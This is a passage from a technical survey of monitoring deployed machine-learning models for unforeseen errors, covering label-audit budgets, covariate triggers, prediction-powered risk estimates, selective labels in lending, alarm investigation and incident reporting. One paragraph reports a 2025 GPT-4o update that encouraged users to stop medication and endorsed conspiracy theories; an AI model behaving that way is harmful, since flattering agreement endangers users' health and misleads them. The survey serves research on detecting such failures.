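Anthropic's Clio system has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026, according to an update to *Clio* (2024), the company's announcement of the system. Anthropic says that Claude now answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation and that the system clusters the answers to the open-ended ones. An analyst therefore doesn't need to know the topics in advance but still has to choose the questions. If every question is about what the user wanted, for example, the clusters may not show where Claude gave a wrong answer.

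The wording of the questions matters too. Anthropic (2026) reports on a trial in which three outside research groups each analysed about 250,000 conversations. Badly worded questions could produce misleading categories, and these mistakes were hard to notice because nobody could read the original conversations. The groups first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there failed on Claude's traffic.

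### New clusters without errors, and errors without new clusters

A new cluster shows only that a new kind of input has arrived. Anthropic's clusters included dream interpretation and crossword hints, which may have been unexpected but are not failures. A lender that opens a branch in another region might get a large cluster of unfamiliar applicants and assess all of them correctly. To find out whether its assessments are correct, it has to get true labels for some of those applicants.

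New errors can also occur on familiar-looking inputs, as happens in a pure concept shift. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* concerns a similar problem in machines, where a system's behavior can change while its data stay within the normal range. Most anomaly detectors rely on data leaving that range, so they are poorly suited to these failures.

An old blind spot can also grow without forming a new cluster. If white dogs go from 0.1% of a classifier's photos to 2%, the number of confident errors on them may rise 20-fold, but a detector that already counts white dogs as familiar won't flag the increase. Asadi points out that the share of unfamiliar cases cannot reveal a change in the proportions of known clusters. Tests that compare whole distributions can detect such a change but not explain it.

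Subgroup monitoring can find some of the errors that clustering misses, if labels arrive. In the earlier example, 20 applicants with forged payslips joined a group of 200 salaried applicants for whom the model's predictions had always been correct. Their applications fit the existing pattern, so they form no new cluster. But errors in the group rise from 0 to 20, which gives DriftInspector a t of 4.4, too low to trigger its alarm. With twice as much data in both windows, t rises to 6.4 and the alarm goes off.

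## Choosing which live cases to label

Subgroup monitors need true labels, and someone has to check a new cluster of inputs to learn whether the model got its members wrong. An operator who can check only 1% of a stream therefore has to choose which cases to label. A random audit selects cases without using any information about them, so it can reach every kind of input, including kinds that no detector has flagged. A targeted audit checks cases that some signal marks as suspicious, and it finds more errors per label if the signal is accurate.

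### How long a random audit takes

Suppose an operator labels each incoming case with probability b. Some kind of input makes up a share p of the stream, and the model is wrong about a share e of that kind. The expected wait until the audit catches its first error of that kind is

wait = 1 / (b × p × e) cases.

Suppose a lender audits a random 1% of its cases, and its model is wrong on half of a type of case that makes up 0.1% of the stream. The audit will then take an average of 200,000 cases to find the first of these errors. At 10,000 applications a month, that is an average wait of 20 months, with a 5% chance of waiting about five years or more.

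By the time the audit catches one of these errors, the model will have made 100 of them on average (1/b). A rarer kind of error takes longer to reach 100, but the audit still misses about 99 for each one it catches. Recognising a pattern may take more than one error, and finding ten takes ten times as long as finding one.

Targeting can make the wait much shorter. Each month the lender gets 40 applicants from a new kind of borrower, and the model gets 30 of them wrong. Assume for now that an investigator can establish the right answer for any application, and that the budget covers 100 investigations a month. A random audit finds an average of 0.3 of these errors a month, so the first takes more than three months to find. If a novelty detector did as well as MINAS did on widely separated classes, it would flag 32 of the 40 borrowers along with about 300 ordinary applicants. Investigators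 who checked only flagged applications would then find about seven errors in the first month.

Now suppose that 20 applicants a month submit forged payslips and look like ordinary salaried borrowers. The detector flags none of them, so the targeted audit never finds one. If the lender spends the whole budget on random audits, it takes five months on average to find the first forgery. If it splits the budget equally, that takes ten months, but it still finds three or four of the new borrowers' errors a month. An equal split at most doubles the wait for either kind of error, compared with spending the whole budget on the audit that finds it faster. That seems reasonable when nobody knows what the next error will look like.

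Randomly chosen cases, unlike targeted ones, are representative, so labeling them can also show whether the model's overall error rate has risen. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful shifts requires such a representative sample.

### Using the inputs to time the labels

An operator could vary the audit rate, labeling few cases while all seems well and many more once there is reason to worry. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, works out how much it helps to base the rate on the inputs, which are free to observe.

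In this setup, an alarm is correct if the model's error rate has risen above a limit τ. The budget b restricts the average share of cases labelled under the original, safe conditions, and a rule may label everything after that. Cao considers rules that choose when to buy labels using only the labels they have already bought. In the worst case, the delay of any such rule is at least

ln A / h(r) + 1/b,

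leaving out smaller terms. Here r is the new error rate, and A controls false alarms: the chance of one within the first m cases is at most m/A. The function h measures how easy it is to tell r from τ:

h(r) = r ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ)).

The first term is the time needed to collect evidence even if the operator labels every case. For a limit of 10%, a new error rate of 20% and an A of one million, it is about 311 cases. The second term is the wait for the next label, which is 100 cases at a budget of 1% and 500 at 0.2%. These figures are rough because the omitted terms can matter at this scale.

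If a rule labels every hundredth case and the error rate jumps just after a label, the next 99 cases pass before the rule can obtain any evidence of the jump. A more elaborate schedule does not solve this, because the rule receives no new information between labels and so cannot time a label to follow the jump. Labelling more often would shorten the gaps, but it would exceed the labelling budget while the model is safe.

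The inputs keep arriving during those gaps. Cao's covariate trigger divides the stream into blocks and compares each block's average input with the average before deployment. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the operator labels every case in the next block. The threshold is set so that only a fraction b of blocks from the original distribution exceed it. An alarm still depends only on the labels, because a change in the inputs does not prove that the model is doing worse.

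Cao's experiments with data from the American Community Survey illustrate why. A model trained to classify Californians by income had an error rate of 17.1% in California, and Cao set the limit at 20.1%. The average inputs in Washington DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts. But the model's error rate fell to 14.9% in Washington DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

The table shows the average number of cases before an alarm after a switch from California to South Dakota:

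| Label budget | Covariate trigger | Best label-only rule | Random audit at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,156 | 3,972 | 82,920 |
| 0.5% | 1,225 | 6,800 | 155,557 |
| 0.2% | 1,293 | 16,255 | 195,950 |

Labelling every case took 878. The label-only rules label cases in bursts, keeping a score that rises with each error and falls with each correct prediction. When the score drops below zero, they stop labelling for a fixed period. One version labels about 11 cases and then skips 1,067, so it labels about 1% of cases on average. If the error rate has risen, the burst may never end, and evidence of the rise builds up quickly.

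The constant audit is slow because it keeps labelling only 1% of cases even when many of those it labels turn out to be errors. Its last two figures are also too low because Cao stopped each run after 200,000 cases. At a budget of 0.2%, 460 of 500 runs had not raised an alarm by then.

In Cao's simulations, the fastest of these label-only rules took about 35/b cases longer than labelling everything, whereas the theoretical minimum for this extra wait is 1/b. Nobody knows whether a better rule could close that gap, so the measured advantage of the trigger may partly reflect the rules Cao chose for comparison.

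### When the trigger fails

If the error rate rises while the inputs stay the same, the trigger has no input change to detect. Cao proves that the wait of about 1/b then applies to every rule, including those that use the inputs. In one experiment, Cao altered outcomes at random to raise the Californian error rate to 27% without changing the inputs. At a budget of 0.2%, the trigger raised no alarm in 458 of 500 runs, while a label-only rule raised one in every run, after an average of about 19,000 cases.

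Cao's hybrid rule gives half the budget to each approach. With a budget of 0.5%, it was only about 2% slower than the trigger alone at detecting the harmful shifts between states. It took 16,151 cases to detect the altered outcomes, roughly twice as many as the label-only rule with the full budget, but it missed none.

The trigger can also request too many labels when the model is working well. After the switch to Washington DC, where the model did better than in California, it requested more than 99.7% of the labels. Nearly every block looked different from the California data and so set off full labelling. The budget did not prevent this, because it applies only to the original distribution. A lender with a nominal budget of 100 investigations a month could suddenly need almost 10,000, even though its model was still working well.

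Cao also tested a version that adopts the new inputs as its reference once the labels show that the error rate is below the limit. It requested 1.8% to 2.2% of the labels in Washington DC, and was back within budget by the second half of the run. It was as fast as the original on the harmful shifts. However, Cao tested it only on the income data.

This trigger is not designed to catch small blind spots. At a budget of 1%, Cao's blocks contained 342 cases. A new kind of borrower that makes up 0.4% of applications would contribute only one or two of them, so the average input would barely change. A detector that looks for unfamiliar clusters could replace this trigger, but an operator would need a hard cap on the number of cases labeled, because harmless new clusters would set it off too.

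### Stretching the labels with guesses

A second model can guess the labels that the operator did not buy. The guesses may be biased, but a few true labels can reveal by how much. This is the idea behind prediction-powered risk monitoring, introduced in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. At each step, it estimates the deployed model's risk as

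η × (average guessed loss on unlabelled cases) + (average true loss on labelled cases) − η × (average guessed loss on labelled cases).

The guessed loss is the loss the deployed model would have if the guess were the true label. Suppose η is 1 and a lender has guesses for 1,500 applications, and both guesses and true labels for another 100. According to the guesses, the model is wrong on 8% of the 1,500 and 5% of the 100. According to the true labels, it is wrong on 7% of the 100. The estimated error rate is 8% + 7% − 5% = 10%.

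The two guessed terms cancel on average, so the result is unbiased even when the guesses are bad. Good guesses also make it less noisy. Judging by the guesses in the example, the 100 labelled applications happened to be easier than the rest, so the estimate goes up. The method requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of the same stream.

The number η sets how much weight the guesses get. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases, the best value is

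η = Cov(true loss, guessed loss) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(guessed loss)].

If the guesses are unrelated to the true errors, the covariance is zero and the method uses only the true labels. In practice, it estimates η from earlier steps. It then runs Podkopaev and Ramdas's test on the risk estimates, and the limit on false alarms holds however poor the guesses are.

The gains so far are modest. The researchers gradually added noise to photos and obtained one true label for every 15 unlabelled photos. The model's average risk passed the permitted level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for the test that used only the true labels. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm. In a second experiment, with a language model answering questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the test that used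 only true labels did so at about 530.

Better guesses led to earlier alarms. On the question-answering task, the average alarm came at step 450 with guesses from GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with guesses from the smallest of the five models tested. The researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is lenient, and a stricter limit would lengthen all these delays.

The quality of the guesses is a problem for unknown unknowns. If the second model also classifies the forged payslips as genuine, its guesses will make the predictions for all the forgers look correct. The true labels correct the estimate only when the random sample includes a forger, so the wait for the first audited forgery is as long as before.

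Using the deployed model to guess its own loss is worse still. If the loss only records whether a prediction is right or wrong, the guessed loss is always zero. The researchers avoided this with a loss based on confidence, which raised the alarm on the photos about 30 steps earlier. But a confident error still has a low guessed loss.

### Correcting for a targeted sample

Targeting labels at cases that look risky finds more errors, but the raw error rate among the labeled cases overstates the true rate. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applications, of which 100 look risky and contain 30 errors, and 900 look safe and contain 18. The true error rate is 4.8%. If the lender labels 50 applications chosen at random from each group, it should find 15 errors among the risky ones and one among the safe ones, which is an error rate of 16%.

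The remedy is to weight each labelled case by the number of applications it represents. Each risky case represents two applications and each safe case represents 18, so the estimated total is 15 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 48 errors, which matches the true total.

Active testing applies this idea to one label at a time. A surrogate model estimates the loss on every unlabelled case in a pool, and the method picks cases with probability roughly in proportion to that estimate. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use the following weight for the m-th label out of M, in a pool of N cases:

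v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1],

where q is the probability with which the method picked that case. If every remaining case was equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. If the case was twice as likely as that and the pool is large, the weight is about one half. Averaging the weighted losses gives an unbiased estimate of the model's loss on the pool.

Berrada and colleagues evaluated language models on text classification, using other language models as surrogates. The median error of their estimates was 32% lower than that of random sampling with the same number of labels. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for a model ten times its size. The exception was a set of film reviews with many incorrect labels, where active testing did badly with the larger surrogate.

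That exception probably matters for blind spots. The surrogate rates both wrongly labelled reviews and real confident errors as easy cases. The method seldom picks such cases, and gives them a large weight when it does. In the lender's example, each sampled error among the safe-looking applications adds 1.8 percentage points to the estimate, so a sample with none gives 3.0% and one with two gives 6.6%. The estimate is right on average, but errors that the surrogate did not predict could make any single audit far off.

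Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, found a similar weakness in ordinary active testing. On two collections of photos, it gave worse estimates than random sampling, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. Their method subtracts a predicted loss from each true loss before weighting, much as prediction-powered monitoring does. It did better than random sampling in nearly every test with 500 labels. It also mixes in a small amount of uniform sampling so that every case has some chance of being selected.

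*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that doctors review live clinical cases with probability proportional to the available models' uncertainty. With several models of different cost and accuracy, the confidence intervals were 10% to 40% narrower than those of a one-model version at some budgets, and about the same at others. The proof relies on a similar minimum, requiring every case's probability of review to exceed a fixed value. For confident errors, that minimum is the effective audit rate. If it is 0.1%, the formula for the random audit applies with b = 0.1%, even if the doctors review 5% of all cases.

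These methods look for errors in order to estimate the average loss well, not to find blind spots. An operator can still use the same labels for both purposes, as long as someone records each case's probability of being chosen.

### Bandits for changing rewards

A bandit algorithm can decide how to divide the targeted labels among subgroups. The standard method, UCB, could take 16,000 years to return to a subgroup where the model started making errors after a long record without them. The 2017 bandit has the same problem if new cases keep refilling the subgroups, because it then becomes UCB. Garivier and Moulines analyse two ways to phase out old evidence.

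Discounted UCB gives a result from s queries ago the weight γ^s. If γ is 0.999, a result from 1,000 queries ago counts for 37% of a new one. Sliding-window UCB uses only the last w queries and picks the subgroup with the highest value of

(average utility in the window) + √(2 ln w / n),

where n is the number of queries in that subgroup within the window. (The 2 is an adjustable constant.) As a subgroup's old queries drop out of the window, n falls and the bonus rises. With a window of 2,000, even 500 fruitless queries are forgotten after another 2,000 queries elsewhere. At 1,000 queries a day, the algorithm returns within two days.

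Because the algorithm forgets old results, it has to keep rechecking subgroups that have yielded nothing. Suppose one subgroup yields 0.3 per query and another yields nothing. By a rough calculation from the formula, the algorithm uses only about 100 of every 2,000 queries to recheck the second one. With 20 subgroups that yield nothing, the rechecks take up about 70% of the queries. With hundreds, the algorithm would spread its labels almost evenly and lose most of the benefit of targeting.

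The best window length depends on how often things change. For T queries and c changes, Garivier and Moulines suggest a window of about

w = 2 √(T ln T / c).

For 100,000 queries, that is about 2,150 with one change and 680 with ten. An operator seldom knows the number of changes in advance. If changes keep coming at a steady rate, the guarantee for either method allows a shortfall that grows in proportion to the number of queries, so a certain share of the labels may go to the wrong place for as long as the search runs.

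In their simulations, discounted and sliding-window UCB also kept up with gradual change, unlike ordinary UCB. One machine's payout rate rose and fell smoothly between 10% and 90%, while the other's stayed at 50%.

Other algorithms try to detect changes instead of forgetting at a constant rate. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) describes one that can detect a change in a single machine or in all of them at once. Both kinds of change happen in practice, since a new fraud tactic may affect one subgroup, while an update to the model can affect every subgroup. But detecting a change in one subgroup still takes labels from that subgroup, so the search must keep checking every subgroup at some minimum rate.

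Unlike the 2017 bandit, these algorithms would have a way to return to subgroups that used to be safe. They would not add new subgroups to the list, so a random audit is still necessary for cases that fit none of them. The window also has to be longer than the label delay. If labels take 90 days to arrive, none of the cases queried in a two-day window will have labels yet.

### Errors that no label budget can reveal

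The calculations so far assume that the true label for any case can be bought. That holds for photos, since a person can look at a photo however the model classified it, but not for refused loans. If the lender turns an applicant down, there are no repayments to observe, and no investigator can find out for certain whether the applicant would have made them.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) writes the observed outcome as

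Y = D × Y*,

where D is 1 if the lender grants the loan and 0 if not, and Y* is 1 if the applicant would default. For a refused applicant, Y is 0 whatever Y* is. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant commits another crime or misses the trial only if it releases that person. The problem also arises in medical testing, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation, according to a list in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024).

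The only errors a lender cannot see are the model's rejections of applicants who would have repaid. In the random audit formula, b is zero for these cases, so the wait is infinite.

The overall error rate is unknown too. Suppose a lender approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants and 280 of those approved default. The lender's records don't show how many of the 3,000 refused applicants would have repaid. If 10% would have, the model made 580 errors, or 5.8%. If 40% would have, it made 1,480, or 14.8%.

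Lenders often fill the gap with "reject inference", which estimates the missing outcomes from those of approved applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) lists reweighting and extrapolation among the techniques. These depend on refused applicants behaving like approved ones with the same recorded features, which fails when a loan officer turns someone down because of something said in an interview. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections often fail even when nothing relevant is missing from the data. If a lender refuses every applicant of a certain kind, for instance, there are no approved ones to reweight.

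Their proposed method fills in a negative outcome for a kind of case when several experts consistently reject it. This may be sensible when every doctor would diagnose a patient the same way, but it is risky for finding unknown unknowns. If all the experts make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the "true" label, and a model that repeats it looks correct.

Disagreement among decision-makers can be more informative. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats their disagreements as a natural experiment. If applications go to loan officers more or less at random, the lenient officers' approvals show what happens when people whom the strict officers would have refused get loans. The method does not help with applicants whom every officer refuses. It also stops working if one model replaces all the officers, because similar applicants then get the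 same decision.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve. The most direct solution is to change that process slightly. The lender could approve a random 2% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, which is 60 a month. If six of them repay, each represents 50 such applicants, so the lender would estimate that 300 were wrongly refused. If 24 repay, the estimate is 1,200.

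These labels are expensive because the lender would lose money on 36 to 54 bad loans a month, and the final labels could take two years to arrive. Smaller loans would reduce the losses, though people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one. A hospital could get similar labels at lower cost by testing a few randomly chosen patients whom its model classifies as healthy. A court can hardly release defendants at random to find out who would return for trial, so some of its errors will go undetected.

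## How operators investigate alarms and respond

An alarm signals that some number has changed, such as an error rate or the share of unfamiliar inputs. The operator still has to find the cause and decide what to do. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that software now does much of the problem detection, while investigation and response still depend heavily on people. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it on a live system.

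### Ruling out a broken data feed

Operators can sensibly start by checking whether the data reached the model intact. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly from banks, online shops and technology companies. Faulty data was the main kind of failure in six of the seven groups. One team noticed a sharp drop in the number of predictions and found that one of the model's features was arriving empty. Another discovered after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data.

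Faults like these can cause unknown unknowns. If a lender's record of missed payments arrives empty and the software fills in zeros, the model may confidently approve people who have missed several payments. Repairing the feed solves this, but retraining on the faulty data could make the problem worse, because the model might learn to ignore a useful feature.

Comparing errors across subgroups can help operators find the cause of an alarm. One team in the focus groups saw false positives rise in some subgroups and false negatives rise in others. Because every subgroup had changed at once, the team suspected an internal fault, which turned out to be an outage in another system.

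The operator can also compare the time of the alarm with the log of software and configuration changes. Most teams keep such a log, but their monitoring tools don't connect it to the alarms. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed data import setting. Only two of the groups had diagrams of how data flowed from the source to the model, and one used its diagram to find a faulty filter quickly.

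### Finding the cases behind an alarm

If the data are sound, the operator needs to know which cases set off the alarm. SAMM, an early system built by the fraud-detection company Feedzai, helps with this. In *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams*, Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro (2019) point out that similar alarms can call for opposite responses. The operator should make the model less strict if a popular sale is causing it to block honest customers, but stricter if there is a fraud attack. If a data field is missing, the software needs to be repaired.

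SAMM compares the model's scores in a recent window T, which holds about half a day's transactions, with those in the window R just before it, which holds about three days' worth. The signal is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of scores,

S = H((P_T + P_R) / 2) − (H(P_T) + H(P_R)) / 2,

where H is entropy. With entropy in bits, S is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. SAMM raises an alarm when S exceeds the 95th percentile of its own past values. This requires no labels, but even in a stable stream the signal would be above that threshold about 5% of the time, or a day and a half each month.

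After an alarm, SAMM trains a second model to tell the transactions in the new window (T) from those in the old one (R). It leaves out features that track time, such as a rising serial number, because they would separate the windows without explaining the alarm. The report lists the most informative features and the 100 transactions that best distinguish T from R. A chart shows how far the signal falls when the top-ranked transactions are removed, compared with removing the same number at random.

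Pinto and colleagues ran SAMM on five fraud datasets with more than 22 million transactions, three from a transport company and two from an online shop. Data scientists then rated 100 reports on a scale from 1 to 5. Unknown to them, 52 reports came from alarms and 48 from quiet periods when the signal was close to zero. The table gives the p-values for the hypothesis that alarms received higher ratings:

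| Question | All reports | Transport company | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a true alarm? | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.370 |
| Do the transactions show a clear pattern? | 0.220 | 0.037 | 0.822 |
| Is this a true alarm, now that you have seen the chart? | 0.00006 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

The strong result in the last row may partly reflect the chart, which plots the signal itself, so the raters could see whether it had been high. The overall difference was not significant for the second question, which matters most to someone looking for a cause. Some raters said they had too little time to study the transactions. For the online shop, the researchers had also lowered the threshold to the 85th percentile, which probably led to more false alarms. The ratings show how far experts believed the reports, but not whether the fraud models had made more errors.

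SAMM leaves the next step to the analyst. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework, now in use at Stanford Health Care, that requires specific actions when an AI system does not behave as intended. The framework covers integrity, performance and impact, and supports decisions about whether to update, modify or decommission the system.

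Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes the Ensemble Monitoring Model, which assesses the uncertainty of each prediction a radiology model makes about brain bleeds and warns the clinician when confidence is low. Its results can also help diagnose failures and retrain the model. Like other ensembles, it can expose a confident mistake only if some of its members don't make the same mistake.

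### Estimating the harm and choosing a response

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, recommends judging a problem in a hospital's AI system by its scale, persistence and clinical impact. A lender could use similar criteria. If its model misjudges 30 applicants a month from a group that started applying four months ago, the lender has about 120 past decisions to correct. The cost depends on whether the model approved people who will default or refused people who would have repaid.

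The quickest response is to withhold the model's predictions for the affected group and send those cases to staff. In the earlier example, the new borrowers belonged to a subgroup with 140 applications and 35 errors a month, so staff would review 140 applications instead of all 10,000. But reviewers need information that the model lacked. A loan officer who relies on the same form as the model may also accept a forged payslip, but could expose it by calling the employer.

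Going back to an earlier version of the model works if an update caused the failure, but not if the world has changed. Retraining requires labelled examples of the new cases, and it helps only if the change lasts. One participant in the focus groups described a model that was retrained on data affected by a temporary event. The model adapted to the event, and its performance fell when the pattern disappeared. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes the wider dilemma that too much retraining can make a model unstable, while too little lets its performance decay.

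The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends a named steward for each model and a plan to pause the model first, then recalibrate it, and finally retire it if problems escalate. For a small blind spot, operators would have to recalibrate the model for the affected subgroup, because a correction fitted to everyone would hardly change if, for example, only 40 of 10,000 applicants were new borrowers.

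Once the immediate problem is under control, the operator can investigate how it reached people. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals supplement routine monitoring with blameless reviews that reconstruct how AI errors and near misses unfolded in patient care.

### Why choosing a remedy also takes labels

A fix that usually works can make a model less accurate when data arrive in a different order. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, studied quick fixes for image classifiers. One fix recalculates the statistics that the network uses to normalise its internal values, and averages the predictions for each image and its mirror image. The researchers tested it on PACS, a collection of photos, artworks, cartoons and sketches. It worked well when these styles arrived in blocks or mixed together. But when images of the same class arrived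 together, accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged model.

The PORTAL system requests a few labels in each batch and uses them to choose between the unchanged model and the available fixes. Every candidate makes its predictions before the labels arrive, so a single label shows which candidates were right. The most useful labels are for images on which the candidates disagree. PORTAL stops requesting labels when more of them could not change the choice, or when the likely gain is too small to justify the labeling cost. In the test with images grouped by class, it reached 51.3% accuracy, which is hardly better than leaving the model alone, but it avoided the damage that a poorly chosen fix can do.

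In three further experiments, the researchers compared always applying one fix with applying it only when the labels favoured it. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the model without the fix:

| Images | Always applied | Applied when labels favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | −5.8 | +2.3 |
| VLCS, another collection with several sources | −11.3 | −0.4 |
| ImageNet-C, distorted photos | +1.4 | +0.6 |

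On PACS, applying the fix equally often but to random batches still reduced accuracy, so the gain came from choosing the right batches. On ImageNet-C, where the fix helped on average, choosing batch by batch kept less than half of the benefit. Labels are therefore most valuable when a fix might do serious harm.

Biased labels can make the choice worse. Suppose that one candidate is better by Δ, but the way the operator selects labels shifts the measured difference by b. With m labels and a standard deviation of σ per label, the chance of choosing the wrong candidate is roughly

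Φ(−√m × (Δ + b) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the better candidate leads by 5 points, the bias is −8 points and σ is 50 points, the chance of a wrong choice is 62% with 25 labels and 88% with 400. A lender whose only recent labels are defaults has this problem. The labels favour whichever model refuses more people, and collecting more of them only strengthens the false impression.

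A lender could compare its old model with a retrained one in the same way. If the two disagree on 300 of 10,000 applications, labeling a representative sample of those 300 is enough to decide which model is more accurate. But if both models approve the applicants with forged payslips, the 300 won't include those applications. To find out whether the better model is good enough, the lender also needs labels for cases where the models agree.

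### Reports from users and affected people

Operators learn about some errors from user complaints. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users posted examples of the model encouraging people to stop taking their medication and endorsing conspiracy theories, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue that reports can reveal "unknown unknowns", meaning problems that nobody anticipated. They propose that operators collect these reports, look for patterns across them and decide in advance which patterns require action.

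Complaints can reveal errors that a small random sample would miss. The lender's random audit of 100 applications a month catches, on average, only 0.3 of the 30 errors affecting new borrowers. If one in ten of the people affected complained, the lender would learn of about three of them. Complaints can also draw attention to refused applicants who would have repaid but who leave no repayment record because they never received a loan. A complaint doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong, but it gives the lender a reason to investigate.

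However, people report only errors that they notice and dislike. An applicant who got a loan with a forged payslip has no reason to complain. A patient whom a model wrongly classified as healthy may not find out for years. Dai and colleagues add that funny or shocking failures get more attention on social media, so a serious problem that affects a small group can go unnoticed.

Analysing reports together helps show who is affected. Analysts use VAERS, the US vaccine-reporting system, to look for side effects that people report unusually often. Doctors first noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the higher risk was limited to younger men. The US consumer-finance complaints database passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond, but outside researchers have found wider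 problems by analysing the complaints together.

Groups may also differ in how readily they report. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show what an operator can still conclude. Let β be a group's share of reports divided by its share of the population. If the group files at most b times as many reports per harmful outcome as the population as a whole, then

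(group's rate of harm) / (average rate of harm) ≥ β / b.

A group that makes up 10% of applicants and 17.5% of complaints has a β of 1.75. If b is 1.25, its rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the average. If b could be as high as 2, the lower limit falls to 0.875, and the operator can no longer conclude from the complaints that the group suffers more harm than average. The operator can't determine b from the reports alone, so they must assume a value or investigate separately. In tests on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, with a fraction of the data originally used to find them.

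### NIST AI 800-4

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), a survey of the difficulties of monitoring AI. It draws on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 attendees, a total of 216, although the document gives the total as over 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. The document focuses on generative AI, and it records what experts said without testing any monitoring methods.

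It divides monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operations:** whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service.
- **Human factors:** whether people get transparent, high-quality results.
- **Security:** whether it withstands attacks and misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws and other rules.
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether it promotes human flourishing.

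Drift and missing labels come under functionality. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale and wanted performance baselines and thresholds for corrective action. They also lacked reliable correct answers to compare the model's outputs with.

The document lists tracking unforeseen outputs as one of three reasons to monitor deployed systems, but it offers no procedure for finding them. Participants mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are easiest to get, and said incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. One warned that automated requests for feedback tend to attract only unhappy users. Others said it was unclear what should happen after someone detects an anomaly, or who has the power to act.

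### The case for statistical tests in digital health

Only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for monitoring after deployment, according to a review cited in the position paper *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). Existing checks are often manual and sporadic, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices that a tool's performance has declined.

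Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to use tests with known error rates. A hospital would first test whether the data have changed and, if they have, whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance. It would then look for the patients most affected and concentrate labelling and recalibration on them. A further test compares the joint distribution of patients' features and the model's correctness before and after deployment. This test can detect a local failure even if overall accuracy stays the same.

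One alternative is to let the model keep learning from new cases. Dolin and colleagues object that this requires frequent labels, can reduce accuracy without anyone noticing, and makes audits harder because the model keeps changing. Separate tests let a hospital keep a fixed version until there is evidence that it needs replacing.

The main practical objection to comprehensive monitoring is its cost. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) says that most health systems lack the staff or money for it. For a rough estimate of the work involved, suppose a model's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, and a hospital wants an 80% chance of showing that the rise exceeds two percentage points, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The hospital would need about 500 labelled cases, even if it knew the old error rate exactly. Checking 20 models every quarter would therefore take about 40,000 labels a year.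 At ten minutes each, that is about 6,700 hours of work, or roughly four full-time staff.

Labels are scarce, so Dolin and colleagues suggest labelling the cases where the model is most uncertain, because it often performs worst on them. That could detect ordinary errors with fewer labels, but it would leave fewer for cases where the model is confident and wrong. A hospital with little money could instead test its riskiest models first and label a random sample of their cases. For its other models, it would still depend mainly on clinicians and patients to report mistakes.

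## What a continual search for unknown unknowns would need

A hospital that labels 500 random cases for each model can estimate its error rate, but may not learn which patients the model is confidently wrong about. When data arrive as a stream, the search for such patients has to continue as long as the model is in use. The search needs a different objective from the one used for fixed test sets, and a procedure that combines audits, grouping and sequential tests.

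### Counting the errors made before discovery

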